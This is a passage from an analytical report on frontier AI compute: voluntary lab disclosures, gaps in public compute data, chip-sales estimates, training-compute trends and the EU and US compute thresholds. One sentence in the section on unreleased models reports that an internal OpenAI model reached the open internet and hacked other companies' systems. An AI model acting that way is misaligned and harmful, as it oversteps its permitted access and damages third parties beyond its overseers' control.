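Companies' past behavior is also a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure. They stopped publishing when competition increased, and competition has hardly eased since. Fist and colleagues hope employees will press their leaders to resume publishing. Antitrust law limits what rivals can tell one another directly.

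### What companies volunteer

Anthropic began publishing some measurements in September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic included compute partly because outsiders can verify it more easily than most other research inputs.

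Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Neither percentage helps much with a forecast of compute, because it doesn't give the total. Safety work's share would be the equivalent of 18,000 H100s if Anthropic's research used 300,000 that week, and 36,000 if it used 600,000. A single week also can't show a trend, but repeated measurements would.

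In December the company went further and released internal data about training, including pretraining loss, but it still did not disclose the exact compute used for each model.

Outsiders with privileged access learn more but can't always publish it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could speed up other developers. If so, other developers don't already know it, and Fist and colleagues' argument that disclosure is nearly harmless covers less information than they suggest. They make an exception for cutting-edge breakthroughs, but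 under a voluntary system each company decides what counts as one.

### How large the gap is

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, tried to forecast AI milestones from public records and found the records inadequate. He then audited what was available on August 12, 2026 for 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. He looked for an estimate of training compute and for METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A forecaster needs both numbers for the same model to estimate how much extra compute improves capability.

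| | Compute estimate and time horizon | Compute estimate only | Time horizon only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed models (27) | 7 | 1 | 19 |
| Open-weight models (35) | 0 | 35 | 0 |

Only seven of the 62 systems had both. Nineteen closed models had no compute estimate, including every closed model in the sample released in 2026. Costa took most of the compute figures from Epoch AI and Our World in Data, so they are often outside estimates rather than the developers' own counts.

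Costa chose the sample to suit the analysis he had planned, and a different selection of systems would give different percentages. METR's time horizon is only one measure of capability, and a forecaster who used another would find more overlap. The audit covers only public records, so the European Commission may already have compute figures for some of the 19 models. These caveats don't change the basic pattern that outsiders know the compute of open models and test the capabilities of closed ones.

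### Why it matters that companies choose

Costa argues that the missing figures are not a random selection, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A forecaster who ignores this can get the trend badly wrong, whereas random gaps would make estimates less precise without biasing them upward or downward.

Suppose the largest closed model uses 10^25 FLOP in the first year, 5 × 10^25 in the second and 2.5 × 10^26 in the third, while the largest open model always uses a fifth as much. Compute at the frontier is growing fivefold a year. If the closed developer stops publishing its figure after the first year, the largest published figure is 10^25 FLOP in the first year, 10^25 in the second (now from an open model) and 5 × 10^25 in the third, so growth appears to be only about 2.2-fold a year. A regulator who extrapolated that rate for another three years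 would expect the largest model to use about 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The true figure would be 3.1 × 10^28, more than 50 times higher.

Selective disclosure can also make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a certain test score typically takes 10^26 FLOP, but some developers need only a third of that. If only the efficient developers publish their compute, and they start this year, the compute required will seem to have fallen by two-thirds in a year, even if no algorithm has improved. Companies have an incentive to disclose selectively, because a low figure makes them look skilled and may keep them below a legal threshold.

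Statistical corrections can't do much about missing compute figures. A pollster who gets few replies from young people can give each of those replies more weight, but that doesn't work if no young person replied. Costa's sample has no compute figure for any closed model from 2026, so there is nothing to reweight. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores don't help either, because they assume the relationship between compute and capability that a forecaster wants to measure.

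An upper limit on training compute is easier to calculate but not very informative. If Anthropic had used all of its estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for a single 90-day training run, at 40% of their top speed, the run would have used about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP. Most of its 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a level nearly 40 times lower.

### Models that companies don't release

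Public records describe released models, but companies also train models that they reserve for their own staff, sometimes for months or permanently. The AI Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it may never apply to a purely internal one. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained to Senate leaders that neither lawmakers nor the public had any meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do.

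The state laws go a little further by requiring companies' published safety frameworks to cover models in internal use. But these frameworks reveal little about any particular model. An internal OpenAI model recently got onto the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose it, according to Fist and colleagues.

For a forecaster, the delay between training and release matters more than the models that are never released. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and companies release models six months after training them, the largest unreleased model will have been trained with about 2.2 times as much compute as the largest released one. A steady delay doesn't affect the growth rate, so a forecaster who knows its length can correct for it.

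A changing delay is harder to deal with. If companies wait three months before release at the start of a year and nine months at the end, the models they release that year cover only six months of progress in training. Compute that grew fivefold over the year will appear to have grown only 2.2-fold, which a regulator could easily mistake for a slowdown. Mulani and Whittlestone warned in 2023 that the delay might lengthen as labs did more safety checks before release.

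One bill in Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, is aimed partly at this problem. Introduced in June 2026, it would require companies to report, without being asked, on internal models that can substantially speed up AI research. Officials would learn that such a model existed, but they might still have to ask how much compute had gone into it.

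## How fast is the industry's computing power growing?

The computing power of the AI chips that companies buy each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the training compute of the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Both figures are outside estimates, because chipmakers rarely publish unit sales and developers rarely publish training compute. The chip estimates are fairly close to the few sales figures Nvidia has disclosed. The trend in training compute is less certain, especially since mid-2025.

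### Estimating one training run

Analysts can estimate a model's training compute from the rule of about six operations per parameter per token. Predicting a token takes two of the six, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes the other four. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the total is therefore

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The other main method starts from the hardware:

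C = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. They lose the rest mostly while waiting for data from memory or other chips.

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, for outsiders to try both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the first method gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta also reported about 31 million hours of H100 time and a utilization of around 40%. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format that Meta used, so the second method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The second estimate is about 16% higher, perhaps because the chip hours include restarts and other work outside the main run.

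The error is much larger when a company discloses little. Epoch AI puts xAI's Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their 16-bit peak, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would amount to between 2.6 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. If xAI used an 8-bit format, which doubles the peak speed, the range would be 5.3 × 10^26 to 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP, so the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest.

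Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula for counting operations should include only those. Counting every parameter of a model that uses a tenth of them at a time would overestimate its compute tenfold. The formula also fits reinforcement learning badly, because a model generating practice answers performs about two operations per parameter per token, not six. Outsiders also seldom know how many answers the model generated.

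### Counting the world's chips

Training runs are hard to observe from outside, but a handful of companies design nearly all AI chips, and most report revenue to investors. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI turns this information into an industry total, using methods that vary by company.

| Chip designer | Starting point | Main source of doubt |
|---|---|---|
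| Nvidia | Revenue from AI computing | Prices, and how sales divide among chip models |
| Google | Revenue of Broadcom, which supplies its chips | Broadcom's profit margin, and how output divides among models |
| AMD | Revenue from all data-center products | The share that comes from AI chips |
| Amazon | Chips in two very large data centers | The share of Amazon's chips in those two sites |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of units | Disagreement among the analysts |

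Nvidia accounts for more than 60% of the world's AI compute, so its figures matter most. For the third quarter of 2025, Epoch AI attributes about $23.3 billion of Nvidia's sales to one chip, the B300. At roughly $43,000 each, that comes to about 541,000 chips. Each B300 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so they count as 1.37 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.16 to 1.61 million.

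Estimating the number of Google's chips takes more steps. Broadcom had $12.2 billion in revenue from AI chips and networking in its 2024 financial year, and its executives said that custom chips made up 65 to 70% of its AI revenue. After subtracting about $1 billion for Meta, the other main customer, You and colleagues conclude that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion. They then estimate what each chip costs to make and add Broadcom's margin, which they put at about 60% of the selling price, so a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500.

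Epoch AI has little data on Huawei beyond other people's estimates. Analysts' figures for the 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025, ranged from about 300,000 to 653,000 units. The US Commerce Department put the company's total AI chip output at 200,000, although it may have counted only chips made wholly in China.

Nvidia provided a rare check on these methods when it disclosed that it had shipped four million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and three million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for the same period total 4.3 million and 2.5 million. Their sum is within 3% of Nvidia's, but they assign too many chips to Hopper, the slower generation. If Nvidia's round figures are exact, Epoch AI underestimates the total computing power of these chips by about 7%.

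Data-center records offer a second, partial check. The sites that Epoch AI tracks held roughly 3.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the 16 million or so running worldwide, which is too few to confirm the total. The records are more useful for individual companies. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggest that two sites serving Anthropic contain about 1.3 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. You et al. judge that this is around half of all Trainium2 chips deployed, which gives a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of two to three million.

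### Growth in sales and growth in the total

Epoch AI describes the world's total AI computing capacity as having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1, but it fitted this trend to the chips sold each quarter, not to the running total. The 3.3-fold figure and the newer 2.5-fold figure therefore both measure growth in quarterly sales, over different periods. The first is higher largely because it includes 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Such estimates depend heavily on the starting date. When Epoch AI measured the total computing power of Nvidia's chips from 2019 onwards, it found growth of only 2.3-fold a year.

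The total did in fact grow about 3.3-fold in the year to September 2025, while annual sales grew 2.9-fold. A total can outpace sales in this way because its growth depends on how large the new sales are compared with everything sold before:

growth of the total = 1 + (next year's sales ÷ current total)

After a surge in sales like that of 2023, the existing total of computing power is small compared with new sales, so it multiplies quickly. Growth slows as the total catches up. The first two rows of the table come from adding up Epoch AI's sales estimates, and the other three from assuming that sales grow 2.5-fold every year.

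| Year to September | Sold that year (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in sales | Total sold so far (million) | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.9 | | 5.0 | |
| 2025 | 11.6 | 2.9× | 16.5 | 3.3× |
| 2026 (projected) | 29 | 2.5× | 45 | 2.7× |
| 2027 (projected) | 72 | 2.5× | 118 | 2.6× |
| 2028 (projected) | 181 | 2.5× | 298 | 2.5× |

If sales grow by a factor of a each year, the total grows faster than sales as long as it is less than a/(a − 1) times the latest year's sales. For a = 2.5 that limit is about 1.67, and in September 2025 the total was 1.43 times the latest year's sales. A regulator who assumed that the total would keep growing 3.3-fold a year, as it did in 2025, would expect almost 600 million H100-equivalents in 2028, twice as many as the table projects.

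These figures count chips sold, and buyers take time to install them, so the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 roughly match the number running at the end of that year. Epoch AI also doesn't subtract chips that wear out, which makes little difference while most of the world's AI chips are less than two years old.

Growth in sales may have slowed further in 2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July. The combined computing power of the Google chips Broadcom shipped doubled in the third quarter, which suggests otherwise. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* finds that the number of chips rose only 65%, to about 800,000, and that faster chips account for the rest of the increase. Compared with the same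 quarter of 2025, the computing power shipped rose about 2.5-fold, in line with the industry.

### Is training compute still growing fivefold a year?

The largest training runs known since mid-2025 suggest growth well below Epoch AI's 90% interval of four to six times a year. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. By September 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which the New York Times put at nearly 10^27 FLOP. If the record had grown fivefold a year over those 14 months, it would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The actual increase is equivalent to only 1.8-fold a year.

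That rate depends on an uncertain estimate for Grok 4. Growth was 3.2-fold a year if the true figure was 2.6 × 10^26, the bottom of the range calculated above, but there was hardly any growth if it was 8.8 × 10^26. All of these rates are well below fivefold a year.

Two models are still weak evidence. Epoch AI fits its trend to models that were among the five largest when they were released, not only to the largest, and Grok 4 may have been unusually large for its time. Developers have also disclosed so little about the compute used to train their 2026 models that outsiders could easily have missed a larger training run. The fivefold figure is best read as a description of 2020 to 2025, and forecasters who use it for later years need a separate argument that it still applies.

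A shortage of chips cannot fully explain a slowdown. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, they could have performed 10^27 operations in about 17 days. OpenAI could therefore have trained a much larger model than GPT-6 Astra by diverting more chips from research and paying customers.

Developers may have had less reason to use more compute because capabilities improved quickly anyway. The top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. Some of Anthropic's 2026 models advanced the frontier with at most a fifth of Grok 4's estimated compute.

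Cost is another reason to doubt that fivefold growth can last. Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and cheaper computing accounts for the rest of the growth. Grok 4 cost $490 million to train. If costs kept rising at the same rate for four more years, one training run would cost about $74 billion in 2029. OpenAI's spending on compute has been growing only threefold a year, so training runs on this path would take up a growing share of it.

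### Limits on further growth

Developers have increased training compute partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5. This can't continue indefinitely, because a developer who starts a very long run commits to chips and methods that will be out of date by the end.

The best length follows from a short calculation. Suppose a developer has to finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. A run of T years gets T years of computing, but with the chips and algorithms available at the start. If these together improve by a factor of p each year, the value of the run is proportional to T × p^(−T), which is highest when

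T = 1 / ln(p)

Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that computing per dollar improves 1.35-fold. The combined yearly improvement, p, is therefore about 4.05-fold, which makes the best length for a training run 8.6 months, with a 90% interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach that length around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

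The result is sensitive to the rate of algorithmic progress, its least certain input. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, the best length for a training run is only 4.6 months, which frontier runs passed in about mid-2025. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute falls to about 3.6-fold unless developers add chips faster. They can do that, for example, by connecting several data centers or adding new chips in the middle of a run.

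Memory limits the number of AI chips that companies can make. AI chips consumed more than 90% of the world's output of high-bandwidth memory in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and prices jumped in early 2026. AI chipmakers could once outbid other buyers for this memory, but buying all the rest would now increase their supply by at most 11%. Further growth has to come from new memory factories or from chips that need less memory for the same computing power.

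Advanced packaging capacity limits chip production less strictly than it may appear to. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley predicted from the packaging capacity reserved for Amazon that the company would produce 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year. You et al. now estimate about two million, over 40% above the top of that range. Forecasters who treat a supplier's current allocations as an upper limit may underestimate how quickly it can expand or reassign them.

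Data centers under construction also suggest slower growth, at least at the largest sites. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest so far, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The largest site in Epoch AI's projections is Meta's Hyperion, which should have 3.7 million by January 2028. If the largest site's capacity kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about six million by then. Epoch AI doesn't know of every project, but any rival to Hyperion that could open by that date would probably already be visible.

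Electricity may be the tightest constraint by 2030. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centers will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as Asianet Newsable reports in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency expects grid connection delays and shortages of power equipment, chip packaging and memory to hold back growth. Developers in places such as Texas and Northern Virginia have planned far more data center capacity than the grid can now support.

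This projection is very hard to reconcile with the trend in chip sales. Three quarters of the increase is about 375 terawatt-hours a year, or 43 gigawatts of continuous power. Amazon's New Carlisle data center in Indiana has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity for 700,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 43 gigawatts would run about 27 million more H100-equivalents. If the world's computing capacity instead grew 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030, it would increase by about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents.

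Chipmakers would have to cut the power needed per H100-equivalent more than 50-fold for those chips to fit within the agency's projection. Nvidia's B300 uses only about 20% less power than an H100 for the same peak speed. Either the agency has greatly underestimated how much power AI companies will obtain, or growth in computing capacity will slow sharply before 2030.

### Capacity to run models

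H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can do arithmetic, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* bases them on peak speed in 8-bit operations. This measure is reasonable for training but worse for inference, which means using a finished model to answer requests. To generate each new token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and stored information about the conversation so far from memory, and its arithmetic units are often idle while they wait for this data.

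The speed at which chips can read their memory has grown faster than the speed of their arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together read 70 million terabytes a second, a figure that has grown 4.1-fold a year. The 90% interval is 4.0 to 4.5, so uncertainty in the estimate doesn't explain the difference from the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales. The two rates aren't fully comparable, though, because the memory figure is a running total that includes the boom of 2023.

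Connections between chips matter too, since large models are spread over many of them. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) rates chips on an index that covers memory and communication as well as arithmetic speed. Using this index and the sales data, Li finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. On average, each unit of raw compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

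If both rates held for another two years, the world's chips could run about 21 times as many agents, but a regulator who tracked only raw compute would expect about seven times as many. One year of data is a short basis for this projection, since a new generation of chips can bring a jump that the next one does not repeat. But even Li's figure leaves out improvements in the models. According to Epoch AI, the cost of getting a fixed level of performance from a language model has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Much of that fall comes from smaller and more efficient models, which let the same chips serve more users.

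## How many models will cross a legal compute threshold, and should the threshold move?

About 30 models were above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, their median is 81 and their interval is 45 to 148. The actual number will depend as much on what regulators count as a separate model as on how fast training runs grow.

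### Forecasting the count

Kumar and Manning project how much compute all developers together will use for training each year, then estimate from past data how that total divides among models of different sizes. To get the number of models of each size, they divide that size's share of the compute by the compute needed to train one such model. They then count the models above the threshold.

Suppose developers spend 4 × 10^27 FLOP on training in one year. Half goes to models that use 10^27 FLOP each, 40% to models that use 2 × 10^26 and 10% to models that use 2 × 10^25. That makes two, eight and 20 models respectively, and ten of the 30 are above 10^26 FLOP. If every model uses five times as much compute the next year, all 30 will reach 10^26. Because small models outnumber large ones, a fixed threshold catches more new models each year as training compute grows across the field.

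Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run instead. Its researchers estimate that run's compute by multiplying the cost of the biggest cluster by computing speed per dollar and the length of the run. They then extrapolate how many notable models developers will publish each year, and draw each model's compute from the historical distribution of compute relative to the largest model. A model is notable if, for example, it sets a record, attracts many citations or costs a lot to train.

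They ran this calculation for three scenarios, which differ in three inputs.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster, 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models with over 10% of the largest run's compute, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
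| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, AI progress disappoints, and companies finish the clusters they are building but don't build larger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect AI to automate much of the economy soon. The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios required an implausible amount of electricity, so the researchers cut the cost of the largest cluster from about $300 billion (median) and $2 trillion (aggressive) to the figures in the table.

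In the first years, the number of models above 10^26 depends mainly on how many developers stay close to the leader. By 2030, the frontier is far beyond 10^26 in every scenario, and the count depends more on how many models the whole field produces and how their sizes are distributed. That distribution is uncertain, and basing it on one past year rather than another can change the count by up to a factor of two.

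The two forecasts disagree more than they seem to. Epoch AI's median scenario reaches 80 models above 10^26 around the start of 2028, about a year before Kumar and Manning's median does, even though Epoch AI counts only notable models. Their ranges also aren't directly comparable, because Kumar and Manning attach a probability to theirs, while Epoch AI describes its outer scenarios as plausible extremes and doesn't say how likely the actual count is to fall between them.

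### Checking the forecasts against the latest count

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP. The newest of these are from mid-2025, so 33 is a minimum for late 2026. This count is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast, but it is weak evidence for the forecast because they took their starting figure from Epoch AI's data. If the count has grown at a steady rate from 30 towards their median for 2028, it should now be about 65. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, which is compatible with a total of 65 or considerably more.

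Forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^26 may already be too high. Epoch AI's median scenario implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027, but few models have a published estimate above that level. Grok-3, Grok 4 and GPT-6 Astra do, as does Claude Opus 4, though Epoch AI calls that estimate speculative. Anthropic has put most of its 2026 models at or below 10^26. The median scenario also assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, faster than the known runs since mid-2025 suggest. This evidence points towards the conservative scenario's figure of ten. But developers have published so little about their 2026 models that 20 more could be above 10^26 without outsiders knowing.

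Epoch AI also tested a simpler version of its method, which extrapolates training compute directly, on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models in 2024 with an average error of five models across four high thresholds. With data up to 2019, the average error was 8.5. These errors are respectable, but the test provides little evidence about the investment assumptions that separate the scenarios, because the simpler version doesn't use them.

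### What counts as a model

Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP could easily be 30 or 55. The lower figure leaves out three video generators, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, which might not qualify as general-purpose models because the EU AI Act requires such models to be able to perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The higher figure adds 22 models that Epoch AI thinks are probably below 10^25 FLOP but could be above it. The list also includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training.

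Six of the 33 models are also too close to the threshold to classify with confidence, with estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. When Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to move any of these six across the threshold.

Variants of the same model are a bigger problem for the count. Epoch AI's forecasting tool counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. EU guidelines treat a modified model as distinct if the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. If a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and then makes four versions of it by reinforcement learning, it has one model under the guidelines if each version takes another 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but five if each takes another 3 × 10^25. Reinforcement learning on that larger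 scale was rare when Epoch AI built its tool, but it is becoming more common.

Outsiders can't always tell which case applies. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, notes that OpenAI published a training-data summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. The omission might be legitimate if OpenAI built Sol from Luna without changing it much, but the group couldn't establish whether it had.

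Epoch AI's tool focuses on notable models, which makes it less suitable for the EU threshold than for a higher one. Almost every frontier model is notable, but many smaller models aren't. In May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, and only 84 of them were notable and had a compute estimate. Epoch AI warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two to three orders of magnitude below the frontier. With GPT-6 Astra near 10^27 FLOP, the EU threshold is now about two orders of magnitude below the frontier.

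These differences affect how many people the regulator needs. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median implies an average of 37 new models a year between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or about one per staff member. The top of their interval implies about 75 a year. Neither figure is a direct estimate of the unit's caseload, because some models never reach the European market and the Act can also cover models below the threshold.

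### Why a fixed threshold drifts

A threshold that stays at 10^25 FLOP becomes laxer in one sense, but it also becomes stricter relative to the frontier as the largest training runs grow. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP as "at the frontier", and called a threshold between 10^24 and 10^25 a very cautious choice that risked covering many harmless models. The largest runs have since grown about tenfold, so the EU's unchanged threshold is now very cautious by their standard.

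It becomes laxer because better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of a each year, a threshold that tracks that capability has to fall too. After t years it should be

threshold = 10^25 / a^t

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports published estimates ranging from 3 to 60. The last column of the table uses Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million in chip costs for a run of 10^25 FLOP at 2024 prices.

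| Yearly fall in compute needed (a) | Threshold after one year | Threshold after two years | Chip cost of a run at the two-year threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | $780,000 |
| 10 | 10^24 | 10^23 | $70,000 |
| 60 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^21 | $1,900 |

At the middle rate, the regulator would soon have to supervise university laboratories. A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would have covered at least 324 models in May 2025, roughly ten times as many as the current threshold did. At the highest rate, the threshold would fall to 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP after three years, which a single A100 chip can perform in less than two days. It is hard to believe that anyone could train the equivalent of a 2023 frontier model with so little compute, so a rate of 60 probably can't hold for several years across all capabilities.

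The EU's threshold dates from 2023. Even at the lowest rate, with a at 3 since then, a model just below the threshold today could do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 2023. That is about 13 times Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute for GPT-4, one of the models the threshold was meant to catch.

### Ways to move the threshold

Regulators can leave the threshold where it is, tie it to the largest training run, or lower it to follow a fixed level of capability. The table shows what happens over two years if the threshold starts at 10^25 FLOP, the largest run starts at 10^26 FLOP and grows fivefold a year, and a is 3.

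| Rule | Threshold after two years | Compute that a model just below it would have needed at the start | Largest run compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | 250 times larger |
| A tenth of the largest run | 2.5 × 10^26 | 2.3 × 10^27 | 10 times larger |
| Lowered in line with algorithmic progress | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^25 | 2,250 times larger |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run keeps regulators' workload steady. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest run to date, Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that it would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise says the 10^26 threshold should rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. The EU's law arguably supports a moving threshold too, since it defines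 high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard that would require the threshold to move with it.

A relative threshold lets developers outside the frontier group build increasingly capable models without coming under the rules. In the table's example, the most capable exempt model after two years would be much more capable than any model that existed at the start. A relative threshold also lets one company's decisions change other companies' duties. If OpenAI trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would rise to 10^27, and competitors' models below it would no longer be covered, even though they were no safer than before. Developers often keep the size of their largest run secret, so others might not know where the threshold was. A regulator could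 avoid the worst of these problems by publishing a number once a year and guaranteeing that it would apply until the next one.

Lowering the threshold makes sense for a government that wants to prevent a particular danger, regardless of who might cause it. Barnett considers an international agreement that bans training above a set amount of compute, and concludes that the limit must fall whenever developers become able to train catastrophically dangerous models below it. Lowering the limit eventually stops working, because dangerous training runs become small enough for unmonitored clusters. Barnett therefore proposes also restricting some AI research to slow algorithmic progress.

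A fixed schedule of reductions also depends on a good forecast of a, and errors compound each year. If lawmakers assume a is 3 and it is actually 10, the threshold will be about 11 times too high after two years and more than 120 times too high after four. If they make the opposite mistake, it will be too low by the same factors and cover many models that pose little risk. Heim and Koessler also argue that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. Society may get better at handling a given capability, for instance because defenders use the same models to find and fix security flaws.

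Proposals for international agreements show how much the right level depends on the purpose. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that four specify thresholds. Above these levels, training would be banned outright:

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Licensing or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified |
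| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |

The strictest of these would have prohibited all 33 models on Epoch AI's list, while the two most lenient would apparently have only just allowed GPT-6 Astra.

The EU has not changed its threshold. In August 2025, MLex, a regulatory news service, reported that the Commission would tell member states about its plan to update the threshold. France and Germany wanted to raise it to lighten the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts supported a revision combined with a way for companies to contest their classification. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April, however, the Commission had not committed to a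 change.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would greatly reduce the number of models in scope. Of the 25 models on Epoch AI's list with a numerical estimate, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 exceed that level. The two models from France's Mistral, the only European developer on the list, would drop out.

The Commission could commit to reviewing the threshold at set times instead of adopting a rule that moves it automatically. In a study for the Commission's research service, published in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. This is slower than an automatic rule, but it lets officials consider evidence that a formula would leave out. It also means a forecast can be useful without being right for many years.

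### Does training compute still track risk?

All these options make sense only if training compute is worth measuring. Critics have long objected that a single number can't capture what makes a model dangerous. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, adds that the AI Act's compute thresholds depart from its original definition, which was technologically neutral and based on how people use a system.

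The objection has become stronger as developers have found other ways to improve models. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by using more inference compute, which doesn't add to its training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that every existing threshold regime counts training compute and that none imposes a duty tied to inference. It cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold. A developer can use extra inference compute, fine-tune a smaller model, reuse parts of existing models or expand an existing model.

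*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests combining the two kinds of compute in one measure:

score = w × log(training compute) + v × log(inference compute)

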